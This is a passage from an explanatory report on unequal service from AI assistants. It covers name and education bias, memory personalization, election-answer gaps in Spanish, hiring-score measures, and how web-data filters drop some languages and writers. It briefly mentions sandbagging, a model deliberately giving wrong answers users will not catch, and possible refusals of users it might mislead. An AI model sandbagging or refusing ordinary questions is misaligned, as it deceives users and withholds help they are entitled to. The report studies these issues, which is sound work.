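Reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, reduced the rate of these stereotypes by a factor of roughly 3 to 12. The comparison covered four models and a set of tasks chosen partly because they showed bias.

The quality result is good evidence against a large, general gap between users with different names, but there could still be a serious gap in one kind of request. Suppose one request in a thousand is about unemployment benefits, and the answers women get to those requests score two points lower than men's. Women's overall average would fall by only 0.002 points, well under 0.1 percent. GPT-4o also graded without an answer key, so it could miss any error it would have made itself.

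### Why the two studies differ

Stating who the user is in a biography doesn't always affect the model's answers more than suggesting it with a name. When Eloundou and colleagues replaced women's names with a profile stating that the user was a woman living in Canada, the rate of harmful stereotypes fell.

Exam questions alone don't explain the contrast either. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on high-school exam questions with short identity labels such as "female", "Black" and "refugee". The model's accuracy, averaged over eight subjects, was between 61.9 and 63.4 percent for every gender, racial and migrant label. Exam questions do make errors easier to find, since each has a known answer.

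The difference in traits is a better explanation. First names reveal little about schooling, and Eloundou and colleagues tested neither education nor English proficiency, so their result doesn't contradict the main finding of the biography study. Gender is the only trait that both studies covered, and in the biographies it mainly affected Claude's scores, which were about 2 points lower for women on TruthfulQA. Caricature probably explains some of the remaining difference, since scores changed a lot between biographies with the same traits.

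An investigator could separate these explanations by asking one model the same factual questions while presenting the user through only a name, a plain statement such as "I left school at 14", or a full caricature. Each type of description would need dozens of versions so that the result doesn't depend on any single one.

### Whether human ratings cause the gap

Poole-Dayan and colleagues repeat a suggestion from Perez and colleagues that training on human ratings could cause this. People who know little about a topic probably give higher ratings to answers that match their beliefs, so an assistant trained on those ratings may learn to repeat misconceptions to users who seem less educated. The conversations would have to contain some clue to how much the rater knew, because otherwise the assistant would learn to give everyone the same misconceptions.

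If this explanation is right, accuracy should drop mostly on questions that attract misconceptions. TruthfulQA contains 437 questions designed to draw false answers from models and 380 others. For GPT-4 and Llama 3, the drops with less-educated biographies were significant only on the first set, which fits the explanation. Claude's drops did not follow that division, and its largest was on ordinary science questions. Its refusals suggest a second possible cause, that training discouraged it from answering people it might mislead.

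*Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models* (2024) describes sandbagging as intentionally giving wrong answers that the user is unlikely to catch. Neither explanation requires that intention.

Human feedback could lower accuracy for some users even if reinforcement learning also made ChatGPT less stereotyped, because raters can often recognize a stereotype but can't penalize an error that they believe themselves. Comparing accuracy across users' education levels before and after reinforcement learning would test this directly, but neither study did so.

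### Newer models

Both studies used models that are now retired. OpenAI still runs a version of the name test, but it covers only gender stereotypes, not the quality of answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes more than 600 prompts chosen because they had produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o mini. GPT-5.4 Thinking did about as well as the two previous versions or slightly better. OpenAI also lists the test in its system card for GPT-5.6.

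Models can still give men and women different salary advice. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) asked four models to advise job candidates who differed only in first name and pronouns. Across 80,000 queries, every model recommended a higher target salary for men, by an average of $5,820. The gap was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $15,915, and smallest for Llama 3.3 70B, at $1,594. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash must therefore average about $2,900, so Claude accounts for most of the average gap.

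The models also ranked 25 terms that a candidate might negotiate. They gave remote work and parental leave higher priority for women, and company shares and relocation assistance higher priority for men, although the prompts contained nothing about family or personal preferences. These results don't contradict the earlier finding on quality, because a grader who sees one salary recommendation at a time could reasonably rate each as good advice and would notice the gap only by comparing the figures. Born and colleagues used only names common among white Americans and did not study whether people follow the advice.

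*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) tested whether a user's stated race changed how two small open models responded to requests to complete sentences from Wikipedia. Gemma-3-12B's refusal rate was 7.5 percentage points higher when the user said he was Black than when he said he was white. The rate was slightly lower for a user who said he was Singaporean than for the white user. Qwen-3-VL-8B never refused.

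Nearly all of Gemma's refusals were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, rather than appeals to a safety policy. Gemma evaded 95 of about 2,200 requests with no biography and 630 with the Black biography. The white and Singaporean biographies averaged about 420, so most of the increase came from adding any biography. An investigator who compared the Black biography only with no biography would have attributed the whole increase to race.

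### Assistants with memory

Memory makes these tests more relevant to everyday use, because the assistant may have a profile of the user that the user didn't write. According to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), ChatGPT stores details when users ask it to and when it infers that they may be useful later. When Eloundou and colleagues did their study, ChatGPT had the user's name in about 15 percent of chats.

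The way an assistant receives a user's profile can affect how it uses the profile. GPT-4o mini produced about twice as many harmful gender stereotypes when the user's name came from Memory as when it came from Custom Instructions, a box in which users describe themselves. The Custom Instructions message included a warning that the profile was irrelevant to 99 percent of requests and should be mentioned only when directly related to the request. This warning may explain part of the difference, but the study did not test its effect separately.

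Fang, Xu and colleagues (*The Personalization Trap*, 2025) placed profiles of advantaged and disadvantaged users in the memory of 15 models. The models then answered questions about other people's emotions, such as what Kevin most likely feels after an unexpected promotion. The right answer didn't depend on who was asking, and the researchers had removed any questions where human reviewers thought the user's profile might affect it.

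Six models scored significantly higher with the advantaged profiles, by about 1 to 5 points. One small model, Qwen2.5 7B, scored 7 points higher with the disadvantaged ones, and the other eight showed no significant difference. Having any profile often affected scores more than what the profile said. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.9 percent without a profile, 80.1 percent with advantaged profiles and 77.4 percent with disadvantaged ones. The size of the drop from 90.9 to 80.1 percent is uncertain because the test had only 33 questions, each worth 3 points.

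None of these newer studies settles whether today's leading assistants give less-educated users worse answers. They examine other traits, smaller or older models, or questions about emotions instead of facts. A better test would ask a current assistant factual questions using real people's stored profiles. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) offers one way to collect these profiles, a survey that guides users through uploading their saved ChatGPT memories.

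### When adapting to a user is good service

Some differences between answers are what users want. A person in Kenya needs to know the Kenyan rules on unemployment benefits, and someone who left school early may prefer an explanation without jargon. But a simpler answer should still include the right office to apply to and the deadline. Users can easily notice simple wording and ask for more detail, but a missing fact or option is much harder to notice.

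One example from Eloundou and colleagues is harder to judge. A user asked only what "RRSO" is. When the user was named Stephanie, the model answered that it is surgery to remove the ovaries and fallopian tubes, which reduces the risk of cancer. When the user was named Robert, the model gave three guesses, including a radiation safety officer, and didn't mention surgery. A single pair like this could be due to chance, but if the name caused the difference, it probably helped Stephanie. Robert may have been asking on behalf of his wife, in which case he got nothing useful. Mentioning the surgery to both would have served him better and her almost as well.

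Adapting an answer to who the user seems to be is riskier when the answer ranks options, because moving one up pushes others down. Many women may want advice about parental leave, but a woman who never mentioned children loses out if that advice replaces a suggestion to ask for company shares. The assistant could instead ask her what matters most before ranking the options.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to their own questions, and some of the answers drew on their stored memories. They did not consistently prefer the personalized answers, and they liked heavy personalization less. Automatic graders chose the personalized answers more often than the users did, so a company that relies on such graders could personalize more than its users want.

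Users' preferences can't show whether an answer left out something important, because people seldom see what the assistant would have told someone else. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that companies offering these systems to the public should disclose how they personalize answers and should test the results for fairness. If an assistant showed which stored facts it had used, a user could remove them and ask again.

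## Estimating what worse answers cost the people who get them

A ten-point drop in accuracy causes losses only when people act on wrong answers. To calculate the losses from a service gap, an investigator has to estimate how many people rely on the assistant, how often they notice its mistakes, how much they lose from a mistake they miss, and what they would have done without the assistant. Anyone who counts poor service as an allocative harm in itself doesn't need these estimates, but a court assessing damages does, as does an agency deciding which gap to close first.

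### From a wrong answer to a loss

All the numbers in this example are invented. A thousand English speakers and a thousand Tigrinya speakers each ask an assistant one question about unemployment benefits, and all of them mean to act on the answer. The assistant answers 90 percent of the English questions and 80 percent of the Tigrinya questions correctly, so 100 English speakers and 200 Tigrinya speakers get a wrong answer. If half of them notice, the assistant misleads 50 English speakers and 100 Tigrinya speakers. If acting on a wrong answer costs $200 in lost benefits on average, the groups lose $10,000 and $20,000. In general,

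loss = users × share who rely on the answer × error rate × share of errors missed × average cost of a missed error

Accuracy is only one of these terms, and a difference in any of the others can widen the gap or reverse it.

| Invented assumption | English speakers misled | Tigrinya speakers misled |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups notice half of the errors | 50 | 100 |
| English speakers notice 60 percent, Tigrinya speakers 30 percent | 40 | 140 |
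| Both notice half, but only 400 Tigrinya speakers rely on the assistant | 50 | 40 |

In the second row, Tigrinya speakers get twice as many wrong answers but act on three and a half times as many, perhaps because they can find few Tigrinya web pages to check an answer against. In the third row, the assistant misleads fewer Tigrinya speakers than English speakers, but only because 600 of them have stopped using it. The formula doesn't count the help those 600 have lost.

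Estimating the assistant's benefit requires a guess about what people would do without it. Suppose that 200 of the English speakers and 400 of the Tigrinya speakers would make a harmful mistake on their own. With the assistant, if both groups notice half of its errors, those numbers fall to 50 and 100. The assistant spares 150 English speakers and 300 Tigrinya speakers, so the group it serves worse benefits twice as much. That is a good reason not to withdraw it from Tigrinya speakers, but it doesn't excuse the gap, because an assistant as accurate in Tigrinya as in English would spare 350 of them.

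The result changes if people already have good help. If both groups would otherwise phone a benefit office that misleads 30 callers per thousand, the assistant misleads 20 more English speakers and 70 more Tigrinya speakers per thousand than the office would. An agency that replaces its phone line with a chatbot could cause this harm even if the chatbot's accuracy seems acceptable.

People also lose time to the errors they notice. If each one takes half an hour to sort out, the English speakers in the first row of the table lose 25 hours and the Tigrinya speakers lose 50.

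These estimates are very uncertain because they multiply several uncertain quantities. Suppose an investigator finds that the error rate is 8 to 12 percentage points higher in Tigrinya, and estimates that people miss 30 to 70 percent of errors and that each missed error costs $100 to $400. The extra loss per thousand users is then $2,400 to $33,600, a fourteenfold range. The accuracy gap accounts for a factor of only 1.5, so adding questions to the benchmark would barely narrow the estimate. Phoning a hundred users to find out what they did with their answers would probably narrow it much more.

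### How many people rely on an assistant, and in which language

About half of American adults use chatbots, and about 42 percent of those users search for information with them, according to Pew Research Center figures reported by McQue (2026) in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. That comes to roughly one adult in five. The figures don't show how many of these people act on an answer without checking it.

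Usage records can show what people ask for and in which language. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) analyzed 686,722 conversations that 54,841 people had with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. They sampled up to 250 users from each of 227 countries and territories and used a language model to sort the conversations by purpose.

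The share of users who mostly asked the chatbot about schoolwork fell as national income rose (a correlation of −0.64), while the share who mostly used it for leisure rose (0.69). Paid work and job hunting were also somewhat more common uses in poorer countries. A wrong answer about an exam topic may lower a student's grade, while one about a film does little harm, so an error the user misses may do more harm on average in the countries whose languages the models handle worst.

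This is only a possibility, because the pattern has other explanations. Daepp and Slaughter point out that in every country students may be the first to adopt chatbots, and poorer countries were at an earlier stage of adoption. Workers in rich countries may also have moved to paid chatbots, which would leave the free one with more of their idle questions.

In Asia and Africa, the share of users who wrote mainly in English was larger than the estimated share of the population that knows English. Daepp and Slaughter compared each language's use with models' average score in that language on MMLU-ProX, a difficult exam translated into many languages. When models scored below about 65 percent in a language, people used it less than a hundredth as often as English. Above that level, use tended to rise with the score. The African languages in the comparison averaged 41 percent, and people hardly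 used them with the chatbot.

Poor service may well have driven people to English, but the sampling could produce part of this pattern. The sample includes at most 250 users per country, so a language spoken in only one country can contribute no more than that, while English can draw on dozens of countries. The richer data behind a high score also tends to come from places where more people are online. Daepp and Slaughter make no causal claim, but they cite Misra and colleagues (2025), who found that adoption in countries where low-resource languages predominate was 20 percent lower than income, demographics and internet access would predict.

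If speakers of a language switch to English when they use a model, multiplying the language's error rate by its number of speakers overstates how many wrong answers they get. Someone in Addis Ababa who asks in English avoids most of the errors the model makes in Amharic. But writing in a second language can lower the quality of the answer, and a neighbor who knows no English can't switch.

The people who lost most may be missing from the records. Daepp and Slaughter excluded anyone with fewer than five conversations because they wanted to study people who found the chatbot useful. A person who tried it twice in Amharic, got nonsense and never came back would not appear in their data. To count such people, an investigator has to survey people who don't use the assistant. Models have improved a great deal in many languages since 2024, so some of these people may have returned.

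### What a worse answer can cost a voter

Election rules are a useful test because a wrong answer can make someone lose their vote, and official sources usually settle the right answer. In June 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a nonprofit that studies extremism and disinformation, tested how six AI assistants answered voters' questions in English and Spanish (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*). The researchers wrote 15 ordinary questions for each of ten US states, such as whether a person can vote by mail, and asked each assistant every question once in each language with web search on. Analysts graded the 900 answers in each language against reference answers compiled from official sources.

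The share of answers that were accurate and complete fell from 71 percent in English to 55 percent in Spanish. Outdated or false answers rose from 12 to 18 percent. Incomplete or unclear answers accounted for nearly two-thirds of the drop.

The error rate is 6 percentage points higher in Spanish if only false and outdated answers count, and 16 points higher if incomplete ones do too. The second figure is closer to what matters for voters, because the analysts marked an answer incomplete when a voter who followed it could still, for example, have a ballot rejected or miss a deadline. But an omission harms only voters who needed the missing step. A person with a driver's license is not harmed if the assistant doesn't mention provisional ballots for people without identification. An estimate should count both kinds of error and assign a lower average harm to omissions.

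The choice of assistant often mattered more than the language. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89 percent of the English questions and 82 percent of the Spanish ones, compared with 61 and 38 percent for Meta's Muse Spark. GPT-5.5 gave better answers in Spanish than any of the four weakest assistants gave in English. Estimating the real loss to Spanish-speaking voters would require knowing which assistants they use, and the test could not measure that.

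Spanish speakers may also find errors harder to notice. The researchers asked a separate set of leading questions about disputed claims, such as voting by noncitizens. About one in six of the Spanish answers had no link to any source, compared with about 3 percent of the English ones. Answers without sources are hard to check, and on the ordinary voting questions they were also usually poor. Only a third were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were. Readers couldn't use length to spot the weaker answers either, because the Spanish answers were about as long as the English ones or longer.

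The harm from an unnoticed error depends on whether the answer makes the rules sound stricter or looser than they are. Several assistants told Minnesota voters that the witness for an absentee ballot must be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary, although the state has accepted any adult US citizen since 2024. A voter who believes this wastes time looking for a witness, or gives up if no one qualifies. Some assistants suggested that anyone may return another person's ballot, which is a crime in some states, so a person who follows that answer could face prosecution.

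In Arizona, five of the six assistants gave an outdated deadline for voters whose ballot signature the county can't verify. They said that these voters had five business days after the election to fix the problem, but in 2026 the limit was five calendar days. The election was on Tuesday, November 3, so the deadline was November 8, and the assistants' answer implied November 10. The error would affect few people because the county questions few signatures, but any of these voters who relied on the answer and waited until after November 8 would lose their vote.

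The language gap nearly disappeared on the leading questions, where the assistants rejected the false or misleading claim in 91 percent of English answers and 89 percent of Spanish ones. De la Fuente and colleagues suggest that models handle widely known false claims well because news media have covered and fact-checked them heavily. An investigator who tested only such claims would have concluded that Spanish speakers got almost equal service.

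The figures probably overstate the nationwide error rate, because the researchers chose states with recent changes, lawsuits or controversies over voting. They also tested five of the six assistants through developer interfaces, which can lack the election safeguards of the consumer apps. A single run of 150 questions per language is enough to establish the gap across all six assistants, but GPT-5.5's 7-point gap could be partly due to chance. Nobody has measured how many votes are lost because of such errors.

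Accuracy has probably improved since the previous US general election. Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish* reports that in a 2024 test in English and Spanish, 48 percent of models' answers contained incorrect information. That test used different questions and only 250 answers, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

### Who gains from an assistant, and who would be better off without it

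Several workplace studies suggest that the least skilled people gain the most from AI assistance. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents while their company introduced an assistant that suggested replies. With it, agents resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents became faster and better, while the most skilled became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. The assistant also made the agents' English more fluent, especially that of international agents. Cui and colleagues (2026) similarly found in three field experiments that less experienced software developers used an AI coding tool more and gained more from it.

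*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis et al., 2023) describes an experiment with 640 small business owners in Kenya. The researchers randomly gave some owners a mentor based on GPT-4, which they could consult through WhatsApp, and gave the others a standard business guide. On average, the mentor made no difference to revenue and profit. But compared with similar owners who got the guide, those whose businesses had been doing well did roughly 15 to 20 percent better with the mentor, and those whose businesses had been doing badly did 8 to 10 percent worse.

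One plausible reason for the difference is that support agents could tell good advice from bad more easily than shop owners could. A support agent who sends a useless reply hears about it from the customer within minutes. A shop owner who cuts prices on a chatbot's advice may wait months to see the result and still not know what caused it. Owners without good judgment may follow all the weak suggestions that a better judge could ignore. The experiment was not designed to test this explanation.

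If this is right, users' lack of knowledge affects an assistant's value in two opposing ways. People who know little about a subject make more mistakes on their own, so they have more to gain, but they also notice fewer of the assistant's mistakes. Cyberey and colleagues cite several studies showing that people rely more on a model's predictions when the subject is unfamiliar. In the invented example, an assistant with a 20 percent error rate misleads 10 percent of its users if they notice half of its errors, so it helps a group that would otherwise be wrong more than 10 percent of the time. If they notice only one error in ten, it misleads 18 percent and helps only a group that would otherwise be wrong more than 18 percent of the time.

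These experiments are only indirect evidence about service gaps, because each gave the same assistant to people with different levels of skill. They don't show what happens when the less skilled group also gets a less accurate assistant. Novice support agents gained from an assistant that was built for their company's own customers and worked mostly in English, so their gains are weak evidence about what happens to a Tigrinya speaker whose assistant confuses two government offices.

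A more direct experiment would randomly give Spanish speakers one of two assistants, one much better in Spanish than the other, then compare how many people in each group registered to vote on time. The researchers would have to correct dangerous errors, so the experiment would underestimate the real loss. Daepp and Slaughter propose a cheaper method that avoids giving anyone a worse assistant on purpose. When a company releases a model that is much better in some languages, researchers can observe whether speakers of those languages use it more and what they use it for. The same method could measure losses if researchers also had records of outcomes, such as the share of benefit claims rejected for missing the deadline. Those records would have to show which language people used with their assistant, which few agencies know.

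### When a model scores people for a limited number of places

When an employer uses a model to score applicants, the loss is easier to count, but equal average scores can hide it. Cyberey and colleagues found this with résumés. Suppose a model scores three candidates from group A at 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, and three from group B at 0.5 each. Both groups average 0.5, but if there is only one job, it goes to the candidate from group A who scored 0.9.

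Three measures describe the difference between the groups:

average score gap = mean score in A − mean score in B

selection gap = share of A selected − share of B selected

rank measure = share of pairs in which A's candidate scores higher − share in which B's does

There are nine such pairs. The average score gap is 0, and the selection gap for a single place is 1/3 in favor of A. Cyberey and colleagues recommend the rank measure. A's best candidate wins three pairs and A's other two lose six, so this measure is 3/9 − 6/9 = −1/3, which favors B even though A gets the only place.

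The number of places explains the contradiction.

| Places | Selected from A | Selected from B | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | −1/3 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | −2/3 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | −1/3 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The selection gaps in the last column add up to −1. Doubling that sum and dividing by the number of candidates, 6, gives the rank measure, −1/3. The same calculation works for any set of scores without ties between the groups, so the rank measure gives equal weight to every possible number of places. That makes it a reasonable summary when nobody knows how many places there will be, but only the first row matters to an employer with one vacancy.

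The measure nevertheless predicted selection well in the experiment by Cyberey and colleagues. For résumés, a candidate's score was the probability that the model would answer "yes" when asked whether the candidate was a good fit for one of four jobs. Each pool had eight candidates, one for every combination of two genders and four racial groups, and only the name on each résumé indicated the candidate's gender and race. For essays, the score was the model's expected grade from 1 to 5. The writers were native English speakers and students from ten Asian countries or regions. The researchers simulated the selection 1,800 times for each job and 1,200 times for each essay topic.

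The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with two outcomes, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none. The first outcome is the selection gap, and the second is the same gap among qualified candidates only, which matters if the groups differ in how many qualified members they have. The two distance measures compare the groups' full score distributions instead of their averages.

| Measure | Résumés, all | Résumés, qualified | Essays, all | Essays, qualified |
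|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score gap | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence (distance) | −0.19 | 0.48 | 0.79 | −0.19 |
| Earth mover's distance | −0.09 | −0.06 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Rank measure | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The essay scores were spread fairly evenly around the middle, so the average was a good indicator of who ranked highest. Most résumé scores were bunched near the high end, with a few extreme outliers that moved the average without changing who got the job. The correlation between the average score gap and the résumé selection gap stayed between 0.13 and 0.19, even when the number of places rose from one to five.

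As a result, a company could choose the wrong model. When Cyberey and colleagues ranked the ten models from fairest to least fair, the common measures often placed models with large selection gaps among the fairest. The measures were also less accurate for some groups than for others, and all except the rank measure understated the harm to white women.

However, the simulated competition was mild. An employer who picks between one and five people out of eight reaches well into the middle of the ranking, where the rank measure works best. When 300 people apply for one vacancy, the outcome depends on the extreme top of the ranking, as in the example with groups A and B. The ten models were also fairly small and dated from 2023 and 2024. Investigators who know the number of places and applicants should simulate that selection directly and report the selection gap. They should use the rank measure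 only when they don't know those numbers.

A small bias also removes a larger share of a group's successful applicants when competition is tight. Suppose two groups would have the same bell-shaped spread of scores, but a model lowers one group's scores by a tenth of a standard deviation, which few people would notice in individual scores. If the cutoff is the other group's midpoint, 50 percent of that group pass and 46 percent of the marked-down group do. If the cutoff admits only the top 1 percent of the other group, it admits 0.76 percent of the marked-down group, which therefore loses about a quarter of the places it would have had without the bias.

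In spoken interviews, a model can react to a candidate's accent. *VIBE* (2026) tested models that take speech as input, using recordings of people with different first languages. On its measure of how much a model's answers differ between accents, tasks where the model advised the speaker averaged 8.25, and tasks where it reviewed the speaker as a candidate averaged 1.97. The recordings came from only 24 speakers, but the same two tasks also scored highest and lowest on an independent set of recordings. Accent therefore seems to affect a model's advice more than its assessment of candidates. Even so, the smaller effect could do more harm if many candidates compete for one job.

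A statistical test in *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) casts some doubt on how much a speaker's accent affects the quality of speech models' advice. When a language model compared answers two at a time, it rated those given to speakers with an Eastern European accent worse than those for every other accent. But when it picked the best and worst answers from larger groups, there was no significant difference between mainstream American English and any other accent. The answers were about equally polite in 88 percent of comparisons, so a user who judged them by politeness would usually not have noticed a difference.

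People tend to follow biased hiring recommendations from AI, according to an experiment described in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). In the experiment, 528 people chose among white, Black, Hispanic and Asian male candidates with advice from simulated AI systems that the researchers had biased to different degrees. Participants showed little bias on their own but mirrored the system's bias when the AI advised them, according to a University of Washington summary. Employers often say that a person makes the final decision, but the experiment gives little support to the idea that this person will catch a biased score. It didn't measure how often real hiring systems make biased recommendations.

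Records from a working hiring tool can show how many people such a bias affects. A Stanford-led study examined pymetrics, a platform for assessing job applicants that the study does not present as a language model. About 29,000 more applications from Asian job seekers would have advanced if the tool had selected them at the same rate as the most-selected racial group for each position (General, 2026, *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds*). Earlier audits had missed significant disparities because they looked at outcomes in aggregate.

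An invented example with two jobs shows how that can happen.

| | Group A passes | Group B passes |
|---|---|---|
| Job with a high pass rate | 80 of 100 | 210 of 300 |
| Job with a low pass rate | 120 of 300 | 30 of 100 |
| Both jobs | 200 of 400 | 240 of 400 |

In each job, B's pass rate is 10 points lower than A's. Over both jobs combined, B's rate is higher, at 60 percent to A's 50 percent, only because most of B's members applied for the job with the high pass rate. If B had passed at A's rate in each job, 40 more of its applications would have advanced.

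The 29,000 figure is a useful estimate of scale, but it is probably too high as a count of people harmed by bias. One person can send many applications. Chance also partly determines which group is selected most often for a position, so comparing the other groups with that one shows a shortfall even when the tool treats all groups alike. The calculation also assumes that the groups were equally suited to each job. And if an employer will interview only a fixed number of people, advancing more Asian applicants would mean advancing fewer others.

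## Finding where groups drop out of the training data and the human feedback

A group can drop out of a language model's development at four points. Its members may publish little online, filters may discard what they did publish, few of them may write or rate sample answers, and the test sets may leave them out. Finding the largest loss can show whether a developer needs new text or only needs to stop filtering out text it already has.

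The same ratio works at every stage:

representation ratio = group's share of the data ÷ group's share of the intended users

If Tigrinya speakers make up 1 percent of an assistant's intended users but wrote 0.1 percent of its training text, their ratio is 0.1.

### Representation bias and five other sources of harm

A low ratio is a sign of representation bias. Suresh and Guttag describe two common ways it arises. The first is that the collection method reaches only part of the population. Smartphone apps miss many older and poorer people, who are less likely to own a smartphone, and web text similarly misses people who don't publish online. The second is that the model is used on a different population from the one the data came from, or on the same population after it has changed. Data that represent Boston well may not represent Indianapolis, or Boston 30 years later.

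They list five other sources of harm, shown here with invented examples.

| Source | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The data accurately reflect an unfair world | An assistant writes about chief executives as men because most of them are |
| Measurement bias | A label is a poor stand-in for what the developer wants | Raters reward fluent answers, including wrong ones |
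| Aggregation bias | One model treats groups alike when the same words mean different things | An assistant takes "he be working" to mean that he is at work now, when the speaker means that he works regularly |
| Evaluation bias | The test set doesn't represent the users | A test on unemployment benefits has no questions in Tigrinya |
| Deployment bias | People use a system for something it wasn't built to do | An agency decides claims with a tool built to draft letters |

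One assistant can have all six problems. Measurement bias often enters along with human feedback, and evaluation bias can hide the rest.

### What exists online

English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (August 2026), although fewer than one person in five speaks it. Languages spoken mainly in low- and middle-income countries are underrepresented, including some with hundreds of millions of speakers.

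AI development is even more concentrated. Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, counted the models and datasets for 6,003 languages on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every language has the same amount and close to 1 if one language has everything, was 0.91. It rose to 0.966 when they left out multilingual models and datasets.

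Among languages that have at least one model, the number of speakers explains only about 30 percent of the variation in the number of models. On average, a language with ten times as many speakers has only about twice as many models. Nigerian Pidgin has about 85 million speakers and 10 models. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers in France, has as many models as Igbo, which has about 31 million speakers, mostly in Nigeria.

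Counts of models in each language show where developers put their effort, but they are weak evidence that service is becoming more unequal. Occhini and colleagues conclude that the inequality is growing quickly. English gained up to 50,000 models in a year, while the languages at the bottom gained about four each. These totals give the thousandth variant of an English chatbot the same weight as the first usable model in another language, though Occhini and colleagues acknowledge that more English models add little. The evidence is especially weak because Burkert and colleagues found that the gap in translation quality had narrowed.

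The study is more useful for separating languages that lack text from languages that developers have neglected. Its index, EQUATE, combines 29 measures of a language's AI resources, its speakers' internet access and their social and economic conditions. By this index, 597 languages have the foundations for language technology but fewer than three models or tools. For these languages, an investigator should check whether usable text exists that developers never collected or later discarded.

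### How language identification loses text

Developers usually start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and sort the pages by language with an automatic tool. The tool has learned which words and short runs of letters are common in each language, and it labels each page with the most likely language and a confidence score. Developers then drop pages that score below a cutoff. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) reports that published cutoffs for English range from 0.5 to 0.99.

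Language identification tools work much worse on ordinary web pages than on clean text. Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026), in *CommonLID*, had speakers label 373,230 lines of web text in 109 languages and tested eight tools on them. GlotLID, the tool with the widest coverage, had an F1 score, which penalizes both missed text and wrong labels, of 96.5 out of 100 on a standard set of professional translations but 68.6 on the web text, counting only languages it covers. The two sets contain different languages, so messy web text may not explain the whole drop. Another likely cause is that for many smaller languages GlotLID learned mostly from the Bible, which is written very differently from web text such as forum posts.

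A tool can only assign labels from its list, so it scores zero on any language it doesn't cover. CLD2, an older tool, had the best score on the languages it covers, 79.3, but it covers only 68 of the 109, so its average over all of them was 49.5. Even these results are probably too favorable, because Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used existing tools to find pages for people to label. Text that no tool recognized never entered the test, and some volunteers could label very little because the tools had found so few pages in their language.

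A tiny error rate can also ruin the data for a rare language. Averaged across 1,351 languages, GlotLID wrongly gave a language's label to 0.006 percent of text in other languages, or 6 lines in 100,000. If the same rate applies to web pages and a language accounts for one page in 100,000, the tool will collect about six wrong pages for every right one. A developer who notices these errors may drop the language.

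English speakers can lose text at this stage too. Lucy and colleagues filtered out the pages that CLD2 scored as least English, which removed pages connected with Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages connected with Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages mixed English with another language. Others were entirely in English, but names of people, places and products lowered their scores. Pages connected with Asia still got the lowest scores after adjustment for topic and length.

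To check this stage, an investigator can run the developer's tool on informal text that speakers have confirmed is in their language and record how much of the text the tool keeps. Speakers should also read a sample of the pages the tool has labeled as being in their language, since even a large collection of these pages may be mostly in other languages.

### Whose writing quality filters remove

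Much of the web is spam, pornography and repeated boilerplate, which developers need to filter out. The simplest filters apply rules, such as a minimum length or a limit on repeated phrases. Others are classifiers that score how closely a page resembles text the developer considers good.

OpenAI used a classifier of this kind for GPT-3. Gururangan, Card and colleagues built a replica from OpenAI's description in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022). They trained it to distinguish 240 million words of Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit from 240 million words of mostly unfiltered web text. The replica gives each new page a probability of belonging to the first set, so "quality" means resemblance to those three sources.

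They then scored 910,000 articles from US high school newspapers and compared 968 schools' average scores with census data. With the other factors held constant, a school in a fully rural county scored 6.9 percentage points lower than one in a fully urban county. Scores were about 1 point higher where median home values were twice as high, and 1 point higher for every 17-point increase in the share of adults with a college degree.

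Suppose one school is in a county that is 80 percent rural, in an area where 15 percent of adults have degrees and the median home is worth $100,000. Another is in a fully urban county, in an area where 65 percent have degrees and the median home is worth $800,000. The regression predicts a gap of about 11.5 points between them, of which 5.5 come from rural location, 3 from education and 3 from home values.

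All the factors together explained only 14 percent of the variation between schools, and an article's subject could matter far more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than those about food. How much text a school would lose also depends on how the developer uses the scores. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference in scores between factually reliable and unreliable news outlets, so developers can't easily justify the losses as necessary for accuracy.

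*AboutMe* extended this work to 10.3 million websites that include a page about their creators. Lucy and colleagues ran ten filters on another page from each site. When they removed the 10 percent of pages that scored lowest on the GPT-3-style filter, they lost 33 percent of the pages by home inspectors. When they kept only the top 10 percent, they kept 38 percent of the pages by news correspondents. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations tended to score slightly lower.

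They found that most filters kept more pages by individuals than by organizations, and that a country's scores had no significant relationship with the size of its economy. Neither result fits the idea that filters simply favor the powerful. Topic affected quality scores more than location did. This may be why wealth was easier to detect in school newspapers, which cover much the same subjects everywhere.

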